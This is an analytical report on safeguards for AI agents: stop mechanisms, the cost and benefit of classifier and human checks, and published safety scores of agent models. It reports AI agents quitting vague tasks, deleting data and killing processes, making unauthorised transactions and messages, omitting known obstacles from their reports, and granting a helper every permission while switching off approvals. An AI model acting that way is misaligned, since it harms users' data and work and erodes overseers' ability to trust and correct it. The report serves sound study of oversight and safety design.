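The small drop in helpfulness is probably misleading. Most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness without the option to quit, so their scores had little room to fall, and the grading gave credit for explaining why a task couldn't be completed. An agent that quits before doing anything automatically gets full marks for safety. Every task was vague, so the study doesn't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon a clear and harmless request. That rate matters because Claude Sonnet 4 would be of little use if it quit 72% of ordinary tasks.

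The safety grade also depended on the calls the agent made, not on the state it left the task in. An agent that quits before a Bitcoin transfer leaves nothing to repair, but one that quits partway through a migration leaves a half-finished migration. An operator who adds instructions about quitting should have the agent call an abort procedure when it quits, rather than just end its turn.

### Stopping an agent from outside

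If the agent doesn't stop and its gates don't stop it, someone has to halt it from outside. OpenAI did this on a large scale after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It paused its most advanced models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. In November, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

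That is fast for a person but slow compared with some accidents, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Halting a model's output also doesn't stop a command that is already running. In the alleged Claude Code case, even if a halt had also killed the command after 35 seconds, about 16,000 files would already have been gone, assuming they disappeared at a steady rate over the 103 seconds.

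An outside halt therefore has to stop the model and any running commands, and cancel the agent's credentials. Without access, the software can't undo anything, so the operator can give the abort software a separate credential that permits only the compensating actions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require that people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. National Law Review describes this group as including AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028.

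Most coding and customer-service agents probably aren't in the high-risk group, so the duty won't cover them. For agents that are, the provider has to work out what counts as a "safe state". For example, a stop button that freezes a credit agent between approving a loan and recording it could leave the borrower with money that the lender's records don't show. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how providers can comply.

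## What do these checks cost in useful work, and how strict should they be?

A stop button adds almost no burden until someone presses it, but most other methods add some to every action. A classifier uses computing on each call, a permission prompt takes up someone's attention, and a wrongful block delays work the user wanted. Whether a check is worth this burden depends mostly on how much damage a wrong action would do.

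### The value of one check

Suppose a check either allows or blocks an agent's next action. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, r the share of wrong actions the check blocks, and f the share of correct actions it blocks. Let L be the loss from a wrong action that goes through, b the loss from blocking a correct action, and k the loss from running the check, whatever the result.

| The action is | The check | How often | Effect compared with no check |
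|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Blocks it | p·r | Saves L |
| Wrong | Allows it | p·(1 − r) | None |
| Right | Allows it | (1 − p)·(1 − f) | None |
| Right | Blocks it | (1 − p)·f | Costs b |

Adding up the effects and subtracting the cost of the check gives

net benefit per action = p·r·L − (1 − p)·f·b − k

The check pays for itself when L is larger than the break-even loss, which is

((1 − p)·f·b + k) ÷ (p·r)

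Claude Code's classifier had r = 83% and f = 0.4% in Anthropic's March 2026 tests. The other numbers here are invented: one action in 200 is wrong (p = 0.5%), a wrongful block wastes $5 of somebody's time, and the check costs one cent.

If a wrong action would destroy $20,000 worth of data, the check saves an average of 0.005 × 0.83 × $20,000 = $83 per action. The check costs one cent per action and wrongful blocks cost two, so the net gain is still about $83. If a wrong action costs only $2, perhaps because Git can restore the file, the check saves less than one cent against the same three cents of costs, a net loss of about two cents per action. The check breaks even when a wrong action costs about $7.20.

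The break-even loss depends little on k, the cost of the check. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's computing in August 2026, and setting k to zero lowers the break-even loss to $4.80. The cost of a wrongful block matters more. If a block halts an unattended overnight job and wastes $200 of work, the break-even loss rises to about $194, which is still far less than the cost of losing a customer database.

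The formula assumes that a blocked action does no harm and that the agent doesn't reach the same bad result by another route. It also uses averages. A large company can treat one $20,000 loss in many thousands of actions as an expense, but the same loss could close a small company, which would have reason to check more than the formula implies.

### A person at 50 cents a prompt

Suppose a person replaces the classifier, catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's hired testers did, and spends 50 cents' worth of attention on each prompt. The break-even loss is then 0.50 ÷ (0.005 × 0.136), or about $735, even ignoring wrongful refusals.

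The break-even loss is about $590 at the testers' 17% catch rate early in a session and $2,000 at their 5% rate after many prompts. If fatigue explains the drop in catch rate, each trivial prompt makes later prompts less useful.

An operator can also have a person review the actions the classifier allows. With the figures above, about one allowed action in 1,170 is wrong. If the reviewer catches as few of the classifier's misses as the testers did (6 of 116), the review breaks even when a wrong action would lose about $11,300. When a wrong action would lose $20,000, the net gain from review averages only 39 cents per action.

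A careful reviewer changes the result. With the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' test, volunteers refused 76% of the unsafe requests and 14% of the safe ones. A reviewer who does as well, and whose time also costs 50 cents per request, breaks even on actions worth about $1,800 and gains about $12 on a $20,000 action. That is probably optimistic for someone who rarely sees an unsafe request. Still, it suggests that human review is worth adding for expensive actions if the requests are informative and the reviewer doesn't see many of them.

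### How much to trust the 83%

The 83% rests on 52 actions, of which the classifier caught about 43. Wilson's method, a standard way to put a range around a proportion from a small sample, gives

(r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here n is 52, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is a range from 70% to 91%.

| True catch rate | Break-even loss | Gain per $20,000 action | Loss still expected per $20,000 action |
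|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $8.54 | $70 | $30 |
| 83% | $7.20 | $83 | $17 |
| 91% | $6.57 | $91 | $9 |

The gain from running the classifier is large anywhere in the range, so the uncertainty hardly affects whether to run it. The uncertainty matters much more for deciding which other safeguards the operator needs. At the low end, the classifier leaves three times as much expected loss as at the high end, so a backup or a delay behind it is worth three times as much.

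The interval reflects only sampling error and assumes that future actions resemble the 52. In the test by Ji and colleagues, which used deliberately vague requests, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. At those rates, the break-even loss is about $1,075 if one action in 200 is wrong. Vague requests presumably also make wrong actions more common, and if wrong actions are ten times as common, the break-even loss is about $100. The classifier is therefore worth far less per action when instructions are vague, but still worth running when a mistake would be expensive.

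### Choosing a stricter setting

A stricter check catches more wrong actions and blocks more right ones. It is worth having if the extra losses it prevents exceed the extra wrongful blocks:

p × (increase in r) × L > (1 − p) × (increase in f) × b

Claude Code's classifier, for example, has two stages, a fast filter and a reasoning stage. Using the filter alone raises r by 10.4 points and f by 8.1 points. Under the assumptions above, this costs about 40 cents more per action in wrongful blocks, so it is worthwhile only when L is above about $775. The threshold is rough because the 10.4-point difference is only five or six of 52 actions.

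An operator could therefore use the two-stage version for ordinary work and the filter alone for the few calls that could do thousands of dollars of damage. Anthropic does something similar for one category, sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier never approves this, even if the user asks, so users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Better information can reduce both missed harmful actions and unnecessary blocks. When a Git command could discard uncommitted work, Anthropic now gives its classifier information on whether any such work exists. If there is none, the command is harmless, but a stricter setting without this information would block it anyway.

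To choose a setting, an operator needs to measure r and f for each candidate policy on its own kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind for the reviewer behind Dots, its always-on personal agents. OpenAI edited records of its employees' Dots so that one action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the part of a message that authorised it. It made 30 cases in each of six categories, including destructive actions and financial commitments. It measured how many of these each version of the policy rejected, and how many of 5,000 real, unedited requests it denied. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised. The denial rate isn't quite a false-block rate, since some of the real requests may have deserved refusal.

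### When the label is wrong

These calculations assume the operator knows L, but in practice the software usually works from a label, such as "reversible" or "irreversible". Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 80 are irreversible, matching the 0.8% share that Anthropic found in its study of other companies' agents. A mistake costs $20,000 on an irreversible action and $2 on any other. The table shows the total net benefit of four policies, first with correct labels and then with eight of the 80 irreversible actions mislabelled as reversible.

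| Policy | Correct labels | Eight irreversible actions mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier checks actions labelled irreversible | $6,638 | $5,974 |
| Classifier checks everything | $6,423 | $6,423 |
| Hasty person checks actions labelled irreversible | $1,048 | $943 |
| Hasty person checks everything | −$3,898 | −$3,898 |

Checking every action with the classifier wastes about $214 on cheap actions but doesn't depend on the labels. It becomes the better policy once three of the 80 irreversible actions are mislabelled, which means that more than about one in 3,800 of the actions labelled reversible would really cost $20,000.

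That standard is hard for labels to meet. When Sufi reviewed the classes he and Waghmare had drafted for agent tools, he made nearly half of them stricter. Labels based on a command's name are especially likely to fail. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Killing a process and deleting a job are routine commands, but the scale made these dangerous, and the classifier stopped them.

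The opposite mistake, labelling a reversible action as irreversible, costs two cents if a classifier does the checking and 50 cents if a person does. Mislabelling a tenth of the cheap actions in the example this way would waste about $21 with the classifier and about $495 with the person, which is nearly half of what the prompts were worth. Cautious labels are therefore fine when checks are cheap, but labels need to be accurate when checks are expensive.

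Staging and backups change L instead of r. If a snapshot cuts the damage from $20,000 to $50, the expected loss from actions the classifier misses falls from $17 to about four cents, and the operator doesn't have to predict which ones it will miss. A wrong label also matters much less where a recent copy exists.

### Avoiding damage and finishing the job

An agent can avoid destroying data by doing very little, so a safety score is hard to interpret without a score for useful work. OpenAI has published both for some of its models. To test for destructive actions, it puts a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace and checks whether the agent overwrites them.

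| Model | Left the user's data intact | Left it intact and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 at launch, 0.88 when retested | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The scores come from the March, April and July 2026 system cards, and scores from different cards may not be strictly comparable. About half of GPT-5.5's careful runs also produced a correct result. The other half shouldn't count as work lost to caution, because the tasks are hard and many of those runs may have failed for other reasons.

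OpenAI used to test and deploy its models with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting. For GPT-5.6, it dropped those instructions so that the models could work more independently, and trained them to avoid overwriting instead. Sol matched GPT-5.5's combined score but left the user's data intact slightly less often. Users lost home directories soon afterwards, but nobody has shown that the change in instructions contributed.

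OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also reports a test that resembles an abort. After a long piece of work, the agent has to undo its own changes and keep those of a simulated user. GPT-5.4 undid its changes perfectly in 18% of cases and preserved the user's work in 53%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 52% and 57%. The newer model was much better at undoing its own changes, but the risk to the user changed little, and it still failed to preserve the user's work in more than four in ten cases.

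### Scores for asking first

OpenAI also scores how well its models ask for confirmation while they operate a computer. It gives each model a written policy that lists when to stop and ask. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, every model scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on both financial transactions and high-stakes communication, and between 0.91 and 0.94 on everything else.

A model that asked before every click would probably also do well on these tests, so the nearly perfect scores don't rule out excessive asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a test for this opposite fault, asking for confirmation unnecessarily. OpenAI took conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the replies. It lists needless confirmation among deceptive behaviours, perhaps because a model can ask "Shall I go ahead?" to put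 off work it could already do. OpenAI published the results only as a chart and uses them mainly to notice when a new model gets much worse. Because they come from ordinary conversations, comparing them with the confirmation scores can't show how much useful work an agent loses by asking.

The confirmation scores also depend on how easy it is to recognise when to ask. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions. But in harder workplace tests, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, OpenAI found that it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of runs even with a confirmation policy.

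Those workplace tests allow a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The table gives the share of runs with each bad outcome, without and with the default confirmation policy.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
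| Destructive action | 2.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but only about a third of Astra's. In the formula, a better model lowers p, and it may also lower r, because its remaining mistakes are the ones where it doesn't recognise that it should ask.

The rates come from tests designed to provoke bad outcomes, which should be far rarer in ordinary work. Each task could be finished safely, but the published rates count only the bad outcomes, not how often the agent finished. OpenAI's published contents list for the Astra card also has no heading for the earlier test of destructive actions. Astra clearly did less damage than Sol, but no figure like the 0.44 shows whether it completed as much work.

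According to highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An operator who relies on an agent's own report to decide whether a job is safe to commit would be worse off with such a model, even if it destroys no more data.

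### A quarter more pull requests

Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). This is the most quoted figure for the benefit of fewer interruptions.

Anthropic doesn't describe any adjustment for who chose to use auto mode. Developers who hand long jobs to agents have the most to gain from it and probably shipped more code before they switched. A rough estimate suggests that time spent reading prompts explains only part of the gap, since even a careful reader would spend 55 minutes on 100 prompts, or 11% of an eight-hour day. Auto mode could account for some of the remaining gap, because without it an agent sits idle until its user returns to approve something. The rest could reflect differences between the two groups of users.

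Pull requests also vary in size and quality, and the count doesn't reflect the time spent repairing mistakes. Comparing the same developers before and after the switch, or assigning the mode to teams at random, would be more informative.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a refusal by the classifier, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. A count of refusals can't show that, because in principle all of them could have been mistakes. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

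### The argument over strictness

Anthropic argues that friction leads people to turn protections off. Many Claude Code users bypass its permission prompts, and in mid-2026 the share of users with rules that let shell commands run without approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Gusto says it adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

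The formula supports this argument, since a check that is switched off catches nothing. If a strict check catches 95% of wrong actions but is off in a quarter of sessions, it catches about 71% overall. A milder check that catches 83% and stays on in every session does better. However, the evidence shows only that people avoid manual prompts, which are one kind of strict check, and it comes from a company promoting its own alternative. The argument is weaker in organisations where administrators control the settings, because staff can't switch the protection off. It is weaker still for a gate that rarely interrupts anyone, such as a 48-hour hold on deletions.

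Others argue that a classifier can't replace careful review when the stakes are high, and Anthropic agrees for production systems. They base this on the classifier's known misses. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but they weren't reviewing carefully, so that result and this view can both be true. With the figures above, adding a careful reviewer behind the classifier gains about $12 per $20,000 action, while adding a hasty one gains 39 cents. The practical difficulty is keeping reviewers careful, which requires asking them for approval only rarely.

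Some evidence also supports a third view, that better models need fewer gates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls model alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer that uses significant computing power. OpenAI repeated its replay of internal coding sessions with 54,218 tasks, and the monitor flagged serious overreach in 0.135% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.063% with GPT-6 Astra.

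Those rates are per task, not per action, and they include harms other than lost data. Used as rough values for p, they show what a better model changes.

| Chance that an action is wrong | Classifier breaks even at | Hasty person breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (the invented figure) | $7.20 | $735 |
| 0.135% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $27 | $2,700 |
| 0.063% (GPT-6 Astra) | $57 | $5,800 |

Halving p roughly doubles the break-even loss, so a better model makes routine prompts even harder to justify, but the classifier is still worth its cost for any action that could do more than about $57 of damage. There would still be a case for gating the worst actions even if a test of a few hundred runs found no destructive actions, because the true rate could be one in several hundred. At that rate, an action that could do $20,000 of damage has an expected loss of tens of dollars.

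Newer models aren't always safer. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so an operator who loosened gates with each upgrade would have done so at the wrong time in July 2026. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into obstacles. The new model had improved on laziness but fell short on staying within its authorisation. The balance between caution and useful work therefore depends on the model as well as the gates around it, and training can shift it either way.

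Test results also have to carry over to real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores are more useful for ranking models than for estimating p.

OpenAI has kept its own gates as its models have improved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit harm, and accepts that its requirements slow releases. The Astra card also gives examples of remaining overreach. In one, Astra was asked to set up an hourly helper for failing code checks, and it gave the helper every permission available and turned off approval for individual actions.

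The risk also grows with the length of the work. In a test of Dots running on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the agent a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, and often changed what was allowed without announcing it. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, appeared in 8.6% of runs with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten. No run produced a severe violation. An operator who bases a gate's strictness on a model's record on single tasks may therefore make it too lenient for a long-running agent.
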